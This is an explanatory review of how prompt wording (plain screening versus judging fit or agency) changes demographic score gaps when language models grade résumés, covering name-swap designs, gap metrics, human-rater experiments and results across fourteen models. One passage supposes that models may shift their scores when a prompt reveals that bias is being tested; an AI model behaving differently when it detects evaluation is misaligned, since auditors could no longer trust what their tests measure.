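# How Instructions to Judge Fit or Agency Change Demographic Score Gaps in AI Résumé Grading

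## What is compared, and how a score gap is measured

Large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now help screen job applications. An LLM grader receives a résumé and a job description as text and returns a score, a rank or a yes-or-no decision. *Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le et al., 2026) describes processes with more steps, in which one model writes a summary of the candidate and a recruiter or a second model judges the summary. New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, and the European Union's AI Act classifies recruitment systems as high-risk. Many experiments therefore test whether a grader's score depends on who the candidate appears to be.

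To measure a score gap, a researcher can make two copies of one résumé, from an accountant with eight years of experience, and change only the name at the top to Emily Baker on one and Lakisha Washington on the other. The same model scores both copies under the instruction "Score this résumé against the job description from 1 to 10," then scores both again under the instruction "Score from 1 to 10 how well this person would fit the role and the team." The gap under each instruction is the difference between the two copies' scores. The researcher then checks whether the gap under the fit instruction is larger, smaller or of the opposite sign.

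The wording about the job description is a plain screening instruction. It calls for comparing the résumé with a job and giving a score or decision, and doesn't mention traits, culture or fit. The wording about the team is an evaluative instruction, which calls for judging the person on qualities such as fit, agency, professionalism or culture match. In social psychology, agency means taking initiative, leading and acting independently, and psychologists contrast it with warmth or communion. A question about fit leaves the model more room for interpretation than a question about qualifications, so associations with a name might influence the score. The question might also just change how generously the model scores everybody, and much of the difficulty is in telling these two effects apart.

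### What goes into the prompt

A grading prompt usually assigns the model a role, supplies a job description and a text about the candidate, names the criteria, sets a scale and specifies the answer format. The grader prompt of Nghiem and colleagues has all of these. It casts the model as a hiring manager and defines three criteria, each scored from 1 to 10. Competence means professional expertise and technical mastery. Agency means "potential for taking initiative, leading projects, and driving independent results". Fit means overall suitability for the role. The model must answer with three numbers in a set format and no commentary. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *JobFair*, also explain to the model what a given score will mean for the applicant's treatment, which many prompts leave out.

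Experiments change different parts of this package, so their results answer different questions. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) change the role from a recruiter working under time pressure to a senior expert with fairness training. They also change the opening clause of a request for a salary estimate to direct attention to the name, the name and pronouns, or the entire profile, though the model always receives the full record. Nghiem and colleagues keep the three criteria and change the text that the grader reads. The grader reads the résumé in one condition and only an evaluative sentence in another, meaning one that argues how well the candidate suits the job rather than simply reporting facts. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) changes the form of the answer, with a short written explanation before the verdict in one version and none in the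 other.

*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) puts four criteria in a single prompt, including experience and fit with Japanese workplace culture. It measures a gap for each criterion and compares that prompt with a version that adds an instruction to disregard gender, but it does not compare a plain instruction with one about fit. The experience score can't reliably stand in for the score from a plain prompt, because the culture criterion is already in the model's input when it scores experience. "Fit" also has different meanings across prompts, from overall suitability in one to matching the norms of a national workplace in another.

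No prompt that yields a score is wholly neutral, because it has to name what to score. The prompt of Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, looks about as bare as a hiring prompt can be. The model acts as a hiring manager and decides yes or no on a phone screen. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, omit even the role and ask the model to rate the application's "priority" from 1 to 5. Keita and colleagues ask for an annual salary. Each prompt is a reasonable baseline, but they measure different things, since the same applicant could deserve a phone call, rank low in priority and command a high salary.

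The choice of starting prompt can decide the result. Hida, Kaneko and Okazaki (2024), in *Social Bias Evaluation for Large Language Models Requires Prompt Variations*, found that the ranking of models on social bias changed with the prompt. Gao (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, found that wording that reveals the purpose of a test shifts the measured gender bias. Two studies could therefore report opposite effects of adding an instruction to judge fit only because they added it to different starting prompts. Vohra and Ravikiran conclude that an audit certifies only the wording it tests.

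### The name-swap test

A name-swap test gives a model résumés that are identical except for a name or another identity cue. Gao and colleagues take the design from labour economics, where Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan reported in 2004 that fictitious résumés with White-sounding names drew more callbacks from employers in Boston and Chicago than those with Black-sounding names. With real applicants, a difference in average scores could reflect schooling or work history. Matched copies share the same background, so any difference larger than chance would produce must come from the cue.

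A name used to signal race or gender also hints at social class and national origin. Wang and colleagues therefore avoid names and insert a line stating the applicant's gender. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentFairBench*, keep names and describe what they measure as a response to all of a name's associations. The two approaches may give different results. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites work by Tonneau and colleagues, covering 14.8 million prompts, in which different cues for the same group had only partly overlapping effects on the responses.

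The test identifies the effect of the cue but cannot establish whether a score is correct. If Emily Baker receives an 8 and Lakisha Washington a 7 for the same qualifications, at least one score must be wrong, but the test cannot show which. A grader that gives every applicant a 5 has no gap but is useless. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) uses a copy without a name as a control, which helps separate a penalty for one name from a bonus for the other. However, the nameless score comes from the same model, and *Beyond the Name* (2026) shows that demographic information can still be recovered from a résumé's prose after the name is removed. Keita and colleagues therefore treat equal outputs for matched versions as a reference point for measurement and do not call every departure from it unfair.

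A comparison of two instructions also requires that both groups' names appear on the same résumés under both instructions. Vohra and Ravikiran found an apparent effect of rewording in their own data and traced it to Black names having been placed on weaker applications. The effect disappeared when they compared the groups on the same applications.

### The measures

Write S(i, n, c) for the score that résumé i receives with name n under instruction c. The group gap under an instruction is the difference between two groups' average scores on otherwise identical résumés:

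G(c) = mean of S(i, n, c) over group A's names − mean of S(i, n, c) over group B's names

For yes-or-no decisions, the averages are pass rates and the gap is in percentage points. The gap's sign depends on which group's average is subtracted, and papers differ on this. A positive gender gap means higher scores for men in Keita and colleagues but for women in Hoffstedde and colleagues.

The framing effect is the change in the gap between the two instructions, for the same résumés and the same model:

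F = G(evaluative) − G(plain)

Keita and colleagues use the same subtraction for their two roles. They subtract each candidate's gap under the ordinary recruiter from that candidate's gap under the senior expert, then average the results. They call a difference between subgroups an interaction only when they have tested that difference directly. Comparisons between instructions should follow the same rule. If a gap is statistically significant under the fit instruction but not under the plain one, that does not show that the instruction changed the gap, because the two estimates may be close together on either side of the threshold.

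The framing effect, F, is not enough to tell whether a gap grew. If F is −0.3, the gap may have kept its sign and shrunk, from +0.4 to +0.1 (compression), or kept its sign and grown, from −0.1 to −0.4 (amplification). It may also have changed sign, from +0.1 to −0.2, so that the other group now scores higher (reversal). A study therefore has to report both signed gaps along with F. Small gaps call for particular caution, because noise can move an estimate from +0.05 to −0.05 without a real reversal.

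Group averages can hide a lot of movement on single résumés, and two further measures catch it. The within-candidate range is the highest minus the lowest score that one résumé receives across all the names tried on it:

R(i, c) = highest S(i, n, c) − lowest S(i, n, c)

The flip rate is the share of name pairs on one résumé for which one name passes a cut-off score and the other fails. Nghiem and colleagues try eight names on each résumé, which makes 28 pairs. If k of the eight pass, each passing name forms a split pair with each of the 8 − k failing names:

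flip rate = k(8 − k) / 28

With three names above the cut-off, the flip rate is 15/28, or 54%. It is zero when all eight pass or all eight fail, and it peaks at 16/28, or 57%, when four pass. A study then averages this rate over résumés. Not all studies define "flip rate" this way. Morla and colleagues mainly use it for the share of profiles on which one group's decision differs from a reference group's, and their secondary version counts every profile on which the names do not all agree. A résumé on which one of eight names fails counts as 25% under the formula above and 100% under that secondary version.

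All of these quantities contain run-to-run noise, the variation in a model's output when the same prompt, with the same name, runs again:

N(i, n, c) = |S(i, n, c) on run 1 − S(i, n, c) on run 2|

Most experimenters set the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words, to zero. Gao, Jiang and Yan describe the resulting decisions as deterministic, but Vohra and Ravikiran warn that a temperature of zero does not guarantee identical results. Nghiem and colleagues generated every summary twice, with different random seeds, to measure the remaining variation.

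Noise inflates the within-candidate range because the highest of eight scores minus the lowest tends to exceed the difference between two scores, even if all of them come from the same source. Morla and colleagues calculate that, for normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, the expected range of eight scores is 2.85σ and the expected difference between two runs is 1.13σ, a ratio of 2.52. A grader that ignores names entirely but has noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 points would show an average range of about 0.85 points across eight names. Compared with a two-run difference of 0.34 points, that looks like a large name effect. Morla and colleagues had made this mistake, with six names, in an earlier draft of their paper. The solution is to compare ranges over equal numbers of scores, for instance eight names against eight runs of one name.

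If both instructions use the same eight names, this inflation factor is the same for both, but the noise may differ. An instruction that makes the model's answers less repeatable will widen the range even if names matter no more than before, so each instruction needs its own reruns to measure the noise. The flip rate can also be high when names have no effect. If every name has the same independent chance p of passing, two names disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which reaches 50% for a résumé exactly at the cut-off (p = 0.5).

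### Raw and standardised gaps

In an invented example, résumés with group A's names average 6.0 under a plain instruction, and the same résumés with group B's names average 5.8. Scores within each group have a standard deviation of 1.0. Under a fit instruction, the averages are 7.2 and 6.8, with a standard deviation of 2.0. The raw gap doubles from 0.2 to 0.4 points, but the standardised gap (the raw gap divided by the standard deviation) is 0.2 both times.

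Whether bias has grown depends on what the employer does with the scores. Doubling every plain score and subtracting 4.8 produces exactly the averages and spreads of the fit condition. The candidates could therefore be in the same order under both instructions, in which case an employer who interviews the top fifth would invite the same people. An employer with a fixed pass mark of 7 would get different results under the two instructions. The table assumes bell-shaped scores and ignores the scale's minimum and maximum.

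| Invented example | Plain instruction | Fit instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Average, group A | 6.0 | 7.2 |
| Average, group B | 5.8 | 6.8 |
| Standard deviation | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Raw gap | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Standardised gap | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Group A passing at 7 | 15.9% | 54.0% |
| Group B passing at 7 | 11.5% | 46.0% |
| Difference in pass rates | 4.4 points | 8.0 points |
| Group B's rate divided by group A's | 0.73 | 0.85 |

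The difference in pass rates nearly doubles, but the ratio of pass rates, which auditors call the impact ratio, moves closer to equality. It rises above 0.8, the threshold of the American "four-fifths" rule of thumb for adverse impact. The same scores can therefore support a claim that the fit instruction widened the gap, left it unchanged or narrowed it, depending on the measure. A shift in the average score and a wider use of the scale can produce this result without any change in how the model treats names.

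A score ceiling, by contrast, can shrink the gap. If a fit instruction pushes strong résumés towards the top of a ten-point scale, two copies that would otherwise have received 9 and 10 may both receive 10, because the scale has no higher score. Whole-number scores also distort the gap, since a small difference in favour of one name disappears on most résumés and becomes a full point on the few near a rounding boundary.

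A standardised gap can also mislead, because its size depends on which standard deviation it is divided by. The example used the spread of scores across résumés. Hoffstedde and colleagues, like Keita and colleagues, report d_z, which divides the average difference between matched copies by the standard deviation of those differences. If the average difference is 0.2 points and the standard deviation is 0.4, d_z is 0.5. If a second instruction leaves the average at 0.2 but makes the answers noisier, raising the standard deviation to 0.8, d_z falls to 0.25 and the bias seems to have halved. For this reason, Keita and colleagues compare instructions using dollars and percentages instead of d_z. Reporting raw gaps alongside the spread and the pass rates gives readers the best chance of seeing what has changed.

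### Directional gaps and instability

A directional gap exists when one group scores lower on average. Names can also change individual candidates' scores without favouring any group, which Nghiem and colleagues call symmetric instability. This differs from what Wang and colleagues call spread bias, where one group's outcomes vary more than the other's.

Suppose a grader passes or rejects 1,000 résumés, each submitted once with a White-sounding name and once with a Black-sounding name. In one audit, 20 résumés pass only with the White-sounding name and none pass only with the Black-sounding name. In a second audit, 60 pass only with the White-sounding name and 40 only with the Black-sounding name. The gap in pass rates between the groups is 2 percentage points in both audits, but the name changed the outcome for 20 résumés in the first and 100 in the second, if reruns with the same name rule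 out noise. If the second audit's split were 50 and 50, the name would still change 100 outcomes, but an audit that compares only group averages would find no gap.

A model can also have a directional gap that barely affects the within-candidate range. If it takes a tenth of a point off every résumé with one group's names, a large enough sample will reveal the gap, but the range will barely rise above the noise. Morla and colleagues report both wide spreads with no consistent order among the groups and small, consistent shifts that do not widen the spread. They also show why the range cannot be used to test for direction. Shuffling the name labels on one résumé's scores leaves the highest and lowest scores unchanged, so the range is the same whichever group scores highest. A test for direction has to use the group averages, which change when the labels are shuffled.

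## Experiments on human raters: vague and specific criteria

Psychologists and sociologists studied how the wording of a criterion affects group gaps long before anyone used language models to grade résumés. Many of their experiments resemble name-swap tests with human raters. In some, the researchers also changed what the raters judged or the rating scale.

### What raters mean by agency and fit

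The expectation that a question about agency would disadvantage women comes largely from role congruity theory, which Alice Eagly and Steven Karau set out in *Role Congruity Theory of Prejudice Toward Female Leaders* (2002). People tend to expect warmth from women and agency from leaders, and Eagly and Karau argue that this mismatch produces two kinds of prejudice. Raters see a woman as less promising for a leadership post than a similar man. They also judge a woman's behaviour as a leader less favourably than the same behaviour in a man, because it breaks a norm about how women should act.

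The two prejudices can affect different scores. If a résumé says only that the candidate "contributed to a system migration", a rater may guess the rest from the stereotype and give a woman a lower score for agency. If it says that she ran the migration with a team of twelve, the rater has less to guess, and women and men may get equal agency scores. She could still score lower for fit with a leadership post, because the rater dislikes that behavior in women. The theory predicts larger gaps for agency and leadership fit than for competence, and larger gaps in jobs that people think of as masculine. It concerns gender, so it makes no predictions about Black- and White-sounding names.

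Koch, D'Mello and Sackett (2015), in *A Meta-Analysis of Gender Stereotypes and Bias in Experimental Simulations of Employment Decision Making*, found that, as predicted, raters preferred men for male-dominated jobs and had no strong preference for either gender in others. In *Gender Stereotypes Have Changed*, Eagly, Nater and colleagues (2020) combined US opinion polls from 1946 to 2018 and found that respondents increasingly saw women and men as equally competent but continued to see men as more agentic. A rater with these beliefs could score men higher than women on agency but not on competence.

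Fit has a less settled meaning. For *Hiring as Cultural Matching* (2012), Lauren Rivera interviewed 120 people who hired for elite law firms, investment banks and consulting firms. More than half ranked cultural fit as the most important criterion at the interview stage. They wanted candidates who resembled them in leisure pursuits, experiences and style of self-presentation, and such similarities often outweighed concerns about productivity. Rivera did not measure a group gap. On a résumé, this kind of fit would show in the lines about sport, travel and schooling. A name-swap test keeps those lines the same, so it can't detect a grader that rewards rowing over basketball.

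### Criteria that shift with the candidate

A vague criterion lets raters decide what matters after they have seen the candidate. Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen tested this in *Constructed Criteria* (2005). Participants considered candidates for police chief who were either streetwise or formally educated, and the researchers varied the candidate's gender. Participants did not see the men and women as having different strengths, but they rated a credential as more important to the job when a man had it. Participants shifted the criteria in favour of women when the job was a professorship in women's studies.

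This can produce a gap even when raters agree on all the facts. Suppose the overall score is a weighted average of two qualities:

score = w × street experience + (1 − w) × education

A candidate with 9 for street experience and 5 for education scores 7.8 if w, the weight on street experience, is 0.7 and 6.2 if it is 0.3. Raters who use the first weight for a man and the second for a woman create a gap of 1.6 points. A candidate with 7 for both qualities scores 7 whatever the weight. So if shifting criteria cause the gap, it should appear mainly on résumés that are stronger in one quality than the other.

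In another experiment, Uhlmann and Cohen had participants commit to hiring criteria before they learned the candidate's gender, and the discrimination disappeared. This result is one argument for fixing criteria in advance.

The bias did not replicate in a larger study by Tierney, Hardy and colleagues (2020), *Creative destruction in science*. The study combined the police-chief materials with materials from a 2007 experiment, in which Uhlmann and Cohen had found that making people feel objective increased their reliance on sexist beliefs. Uhlmann was also on the replication team. Male evaluators slightly favoured women, by 0.128 standard deviations, and female evaluators had no consistent preference. The candidate's gender had no overall effect on the hiring criteria, although participants who considered themselves highly objective shifted the criteria towards the female candidate. Of 194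 researchers who forecast the result, 184 had expected male evaluators to discriminate against women.

Tierney and colleagues suspect that some of the men overcorrected for fear of appearing sexist. Participants who had been in similar studies, or who strongly rejected sexist beliefs, tended to favour women. The replication did not include the experiment on committing to criteria beforehand, so the evidence for that remedy still comes from the original small study.

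Another dataset in the same paper, on how people weigh scientific evidence about child care, suggests a limit to the remedy. Participants interpreted ambiguous evidence in line with what they already believed, and committing to criteria beforehand did not change this. Tierney and colleagues explain that commitment was supposed to restrain wishful thinking, but these participants were following their beliefs, not their wishes.

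Descriptions of the employer may also affect a gap. In experiments by Castilla and Benard (2010), participants with managerial experience gave a man a larger bonus than an equally qualified woman when the company's stated values emphasised merit. One possible reason is that people who believe they are being objective check their judgments less. In the replication by Tierney and colleagues, male evaluators who felt objective became more favourable to women, which weakens that explanation, but the replication did not repeat the bonus experiment.

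### A grade-level scale and a rubric

The most direct comparison of a vague criterion with a specific one is an experiment with 1,549 American teachers, described in *How to Reduce Racial Bias in Grading* (Quinn, 2021). Each teacher read a short account of a weekend, in a child's handwriting, supposedly by a boy in second grade. The boy mentioned a brother called Dashawn in one version and Connor in the other. Teachers first rated the writing on a seven-point scale from far below to far above grade level, without being given a definition of grade level. On a separate screen, they then used a four-point rubric to rate how well it recounted an event. The table gives the share of teachers who rated the writing at or above a cut-off on each scale, adjusted for the teachers' backgrounds.

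| Scale and cut-off | Connor | Dashawn | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-level scale: at grade level or above | 35.3% | 30.6% | 4.7 points |
| Rubric: recounts an event with some detail, or better | 37.0% | 36.4% | 0.6 points |

The gap was 4.1 points smaller on the rubric than on the grade-level scale. Pass rates were similar on the two scales, so a ceiling or floor effect is unlikely to explain the difference. Quinn reports that the gap was statistically significant on the grade-level scale and not on the rubric, but the difference between the two gaps has to be tested separately. If half the teachers saw each version, each gap has a standard error of about 2.4 points, and the 4.7-point gap on the grade-level scale is only just distinguishable from zero. The 4.1-point difference is distinguishable from zero only if the same teacher's two ratings correlate at about 0.6 or higher.

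The two ratings also differed in ways other than specificity. The rubric had four points instead of seven, which Quinn acknowledges could have affected the result, and it covered one skill rather than the quality of the writing as a whole. Teachers always used the rubric second, which kept its wording from influencing the grade-level rating but gave them a chance to reconsider before the second rating.

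Quinn found no relationship between the strength of teachers' stereotypes and the size of their score gaps, although one would be expected if a vague scale lets stereotypes in. The measures were an implicit association test, which uses reaction times to estimate how closely a person links race with competence, and a direct question about warmth towards each group. The study could have missed a real relationship, because only 675 teachers produced valid scores on the reaction-time test and researchers have questioned its validity for individuals. In exploratory analyses, the grade-level gap was about 8 points among white teachers, and there was no evidence of a gap among teachers of colour.

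A more recent French experiment assigned the grading method at random, which removes the problem of order. *Can Racial Bias in Teachers' Decisions Be Reduced?* reports preliminary results from 631 teachers who graded an essay bearing a North African or French name, with or without a rubric. Grades showed no overall gap by origin, so the rubric had none to remove. Teachers nevertheless discriminated against the students with North African names when they judged potential and recommended an academic track. Rating a student's potential requires a prediction about a person, like judging whether an applicant would fit, whereas grading an essay is closer to scoring a résumé's qualifications.

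### The number of points on the scale

Lauren Rivera and András Tilcsik (2019), in *Scaling Down Inequality*, studied more than 100,000 student ratings from a university that changed its teaching evaluations from a ten-point scale to a six-point one. In the most male-dominated fields, men received higher ratings than women on the ten-point scale, and the gap nearly disappeared on the six-point scale. Other changes at the university could have explained this, so Rivera and Tilcsik also ran an experiment. They gave all participants the same lecture transcript, randomly varied the instructor's gender and the number of points on the scale, and found a similar result.

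They argue that people associate a 10 with perfection and associate brilliance with men. People don't associate a 6 with perfection in the same way, so raters are more willing to give it to women. If they are right, the shorter scale only makes the stereotype less visible in the scores and doesn't remove it.

The rating scale may also affect racial gaps. According to the magazine Yale Scientific, Tristan Botelho of the Yale School of Management and colleagues studied an online labour platform that suddenly replaced five-star ratings with a thumbs up or thumbs down, and found that the racial disparity in reviews shrank. The number of rating levels may have mattered more here than the star system's associations. A customer who would take one star off a good review can't express that small a deduction with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Comparing the two systems also requires a common measure,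 because a gap in stars and a gap in approval rates are in different units.

### Predictions for an LLM grader

These studies suggest hypotheses about LLM graders that need to be tested on models. A model learns from text that people wrote, so it may have acquired similar associations between names and traits. But several of the human explanations depend on motives or experiences that a model may not have. Uhlmann and Cohen thought that people adjust criteria to justify a preference while still feeling objective. Rivera's interviewers compared candidates with themselves, including their leisure pursuits, which a model doesn't have. Developers also train models further after this initial learning, which can weaken an association or shift scores in the opposite direction. Even with human raters, the police-chief materials produced a different result about fifteen years later.

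The experiments suggest three reasons wording might change a gap: vague criteria leave room for stereotypes, trait words bring particular stereotypes to mind, and the numbers on a scale have their own associations.

If vagueness is responsible, an LLM grader should show larger gaps under any loosely defined criterion, including "overall quality", and smaller gaps when the prompt defines what earns each score. The gaps should be largest on résumés with thin or uneven evidence. But plain screening instructions are often vague too. "Score this résumé against the job description from 1 to 10" is closer to Quinn's grade-level scale than to the rubric, so replacing it with a question about fit might add little to the gap. Quinn's result is therefore a stronger reason to expect a detailed rubric to narrow the gap than to expect the word "fit" to widen it.

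If trait words are responsible, the direction of the gap should depend on the trait. A question about agency should favour men's names and a question about warmth should favour women's, even if both questions are equally vague. A precise definition of agency would then help less than the vagueness explanation predicts. A researcher could compare four criteria on the same résumés:

- overall quality, with no definition
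- agency, with no definition
- agency, scored by the number and size of projects the candidate led
- experience, scored by years in similar jobs

Vagueness predicts gaps under the two undefined criteria. Trait words predict gaps under the two agency criteria.

If scale labels explain the gap, it should change when the criterion stays the same and only the numbers differ. The gap should be concentrated in the top score, with one group receiving fewer 10s, and it should shrink on a six-point scale. But a six-point scale is also coarser, and rounding alone can hide small differences. A scale from 0 to 9 would help separate the two explanations, because it has as many points as a scale from 1 to 10 but no 10. If the gap shrinks on that scale, the label probably matters. If it shrinks only on the six-point scale, coarseness is the more likely cause.

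Fixing the criteria in advance is harder to carry over to LLM graders. Uhlmann and Cohen's participants committed to criteria before they knew the candidate's gender, whereas an LLM grader usually receives the criteria and the name in one prompt. The closest equivalent is to set the weights in a separate step, before the model receives any résumé. This would keep the weights from shifting with the name, but the model could still treat the same résumé line as stronger evidence under one name than under another. The child-care data suggest that prior associations of this kind can persist even after raters commit to criteria.

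Overcorrection could also reverse the expected gap. If training has made a model favour women or Black applicants when a prompt resembles a test of bias, an evaluative instruction might strengthen that tendency by asking about the person and so making the test's purpose easier to guess. This is plausible because Gao found that such cues shift measured gender bias. A gap in favour of women under an agency instruction would then contradict role congruity theory's prediction, but it would not show that the model lacks the stereotype.

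## Score gaps under plain screening instructions

Three large experiments estimate the score gap between demographic groups under a more or less plain screening instruction. Their estimates differ in direction, partly because they used different models and partly because they gave the models different tasks.

### One callback prompt, fourteen models

The yes-or-no prompt of Gao and colleagues is the plainest of the three. The model must "decide whether to advance this candidate to a callback (phone screen)", with no mention of personality, culture or fit. Other yes-or-no prompts introduce these by describing the company. The only job details given are the firm, job title, location and posting date, so the model has to infer what the job requires. Nghiem and colleagues, by contrast, ask their graders about agency and fit even when the résumé is ordinary.

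Gao and colleagues used 6,007 real postings for entry-level American jobs, matched to the mix of firms in an earlier field experiment on Fortune 500 employers. For each usable posting, they built four pairs of profiles with the same education, work history, age and gender, and gave one profile in each pair a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. This made 24,024 pairs per model. They also compared men's and women's names within each race, which made 48,048 pairs.

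In the table, a positive gap means more callbacks for White names or for men's names. In a split pair, only one of the two names got a callback. A dagger marks a gap whose 95% confidence interval includes zero.

| Model | Year | Race gap (points) | Split race pairs | Gender gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2023 | +2.12 | 5.8% | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2024 | −0.35† | 9.5% | −5.80 |
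| GPT-4o-mini | 2024 | −0.61 | 3.8% | −1.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2024 | −3.01 | 15.2% | −0.84 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 2024 | −0.16† | 3.7% | −0.53 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 2025 | −0.37 | 8.1% | −0.03† |
| GPT-oss-120b | 2025 | −0.16† | 11.7% | −0.68 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 2025 | −1.04 | 9.2% | −2.12 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2025 | −0.70 | 4.1% | −0.41 |
| Grok-4.1-fast | 2025 | −0.40 | 6.9% | not tested |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2026 | −1.04 | 5.6% | −0.63 |
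| GPT-5.4-mini | 2026 | −0.14† | 7.4% | +0.11† |
| Gemma-4-31B | 2026 | −0.67 | 2.3% | −0.18 |
| GLM-5.1 | 2026 | −1.60 | 5.9% | −0.67 |

GPT-3.5-turbo favoured White candidates by more than the 1.6 points the field experiment found among human employers. None of the thirteen later models favoured White candidates. Nine favoured Black candidates, although the results for Gemini and Grok are not statistically significant after correcting for testing fourteen models. On gender, ten of the twelve later models favoured women. Wang and colleagues had already reported reversed gender gaps in *JobFair* in 2024.

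Most of these gaps are small, but Claude 3 Haiku's 5.8-point gender gap is not. The model called back only about 25% of candidates overall, so it called back roughly 28% of women and 22% of men. The men's rate is 0.79 times the women's, just below the four-fifths threshold.

GPT-oss-120b had almost no race gap, but it gave the two names different answers on 11.7% of pairs. Gemma had a larger race gap but gave different answers on only 2.3% of pairs. Gao and colleagues did not repeat runs with the same name, so some of these differences may be random variation between runs.

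### How far the change between generations goes

Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training first pushed models from favouring White candidates to favouring Black ones, and then towards neutrality as the methods matured. OpenAI's models fit this account, with gaps moving from +2.12 to −0.61 to −0.14. But GLM-5.1, the newest model in the table, has the second-largest gap in favour of Black candidates. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026), which covers 29 models and 177 occupations, also reaches a conclusion that is hard to reconcile with a steady move towards neutrality.

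The comparison of older and newer models includes only one from 2023, GPT-3.5-turbo. It called back 91% of candidates, while the later models called back between 13% and 78% in the race test. Gaps at such different rates are hard to compare. If each decision comes from a bell-shaped underlying score, GPT-3.5-turbo's gap of 2.12 points corresponds to about 0.13 standard deviations, and Llama-3.1-8B's gap of 3.01 points to about 0.08. Llama-3.1-8B would then have the smaller gap in underlying scores despite its larger gap in callbacks.

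GPT-3.5-turbo also accounts for a second finding. Gao and colleagues report that models which favour Black names tend to favour women's names too, and take this as a sign of a common cause in training. The correlation between the race and gender gaps is about 0.3 across the thirteen models with both results, but about −0.07 without GPT-3.5-turbo, so the race gap does not predict the gender gap among the later models.

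With the same prompt, GPT-oss-120b's overall callback rate was 13% in the race test and 45% in the gender test. Gao and colleagues don't explain the difference, but it shows the risk of using a baseline from another run.

### Scores by race and gender together

GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured women in a different experiment. An, Huang, Lin and Tai (2025) constructed about 361,000 résumés with randomly assigned experience, education and skills, and chose names that signalled race and gender. Five models then scored the résumés from 0 to 100. Because so many résumés were randomized, the groups' qualifications should be almost equal on average, even though the résumés were not matched copies. *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), the researchers' summary on VoxDev, gives these results for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The figures in the last column apply if an employer advances everyone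 who scores at least 80, about 35% of applicants.

| Group | Score compared with White men | Chance of advancing compared with White men |
|---|---|---|
| Black women | +0.379 | +1.7 points |
| White women | +0.223 | +1.4 points |
| Black men | −0.303 | −1.4 points |

All five models scored women higher than men, and most scored Black men lower than White men. An audit of race alone would have missed most of these gaps. If the four groups are the same size, Black candidates score only 0.07 points below White candidates on average, because Black women score 0.16 points above White women, which offsets much of the 0.30-point gap between Black men and White men.

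The same model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, called back men more often than women under the yes-or-no prompt of Gao and colleagues. The different cut-offs may explain this. A model that calls back 91% of candidates in effect rejects the bottom tenth, whereas a cut-off of 80 selects the top third, and a model could favour men in the first task and women in the second. The two teams also used different profiles and may have used different versions of the model. Neither team tried the other's prompt, so the cause is unknown. The disagreement weakens the claim that the gender gap reversed after 2023, since a 2023 model already favoured women when asked for a score.

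### Opposite gaps in different occupations

The third experiment found an average gender gap near zero in screening scores, according to Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026). In the experiment, published in PNAS in November 2026 as *Automating inequality?*, six models, including GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek 3.2, wrote 35,280 résumés for 98 American occupations and then graded them. Bot Mutiny reports that the researchers assigned the applicant's gender at random in the prompts.

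Within occupations, the score gap between women and men varied with the share of jobs held by women. Antipov (2026) reports in *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ* that women scored about 2.7% lower than men in occupations where they hold fewer than 10% of the jobs, and higher by about the same amount where they hold more than 80%. On a score of 70, 2.7% is 1.9 points. In a simulated first screening for the most male-dominated occupations, the lower scores made women 4.8 percentage points less likely to be shortlisted.

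This baseline is less plain than the other two because, according to Antipov, the models judged how suitable the candidate was for the job, which is close to asking about overall fit without defining it. The score gaps may therefore already include some of what a fit instruction would add.

The design also differs from an ordinary name-swap test because the models wrote the résumés. They described women more often than men as friendly, helpful to colleagues and willing to take on extra duties. After the researchers removed names, pronouns and other direct signs of gender, a separate program could still identify the assigned gender 81% of the time. So a woman's lower score could come from the text, the grader's response to her gender, or both. To isolate the grader's response, the researchers changed only the stated gender on a finished résumé, and the scores still changed. More detail about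 education and experience made the résumés less stereotyped but did not remove the bias in grading.

The researchers stated the applicant's gender outright in most of the experiment. When they signalled it with a name instead, five of the six models still recommended lower pay for women in occupations with large pay gaps, but GPT 5.4 recommended higher pay for women.

A request for gender neutrality changed almost nothing, while an instruction to favour women raised their scores by more than 20%, as Carlos Carrasco Farré of Toulouse Business School notes in SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026). He also thinks the occupational pattern explains why earlier studies contradicted each other, since opposite gaps cancel out in an average. That can be only part of the explanation. In An and colleagues' experiment, women had the advantage in both male-dominated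 and female-dominated occupations, so no mix of occupations would have produced a gap in favour of men.

*Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination* (Elass, Gauthier and colleagues, 2024), from an earlier stage of the Bocconi project, did find that leading models discriminated against women overall, most strongly in male-dominated or highly unequal occupations. By 2026, with newer models, the average gap had nearly disappeared, but women were still at a disadvantage in male-dominated work. Averages can also hide disparities in real hiring. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues studied real applications and found racial disparities in individual positions that disappeared when they pooled the data.

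None of the three experiments included a model from the second half of 2026, so an employer using a newer model would have to measure even the direction of its score gap under plain instructions.

### What the baseline does to a framing effect

A framing effect can amplify, compress or reverse a gap, depending on the model's baseline. Suppose adding a question about fit moves the race gap by half a point towards White names in every model. The plain gaps below come from Gao and colleagues, and the shift is invented.

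| Model | Plain gap | Gap with the fit question | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +2.62 | amplification |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 | +0.36 | reversal |
| GLM-5.1 | −1.60 | −1.10 | compression |

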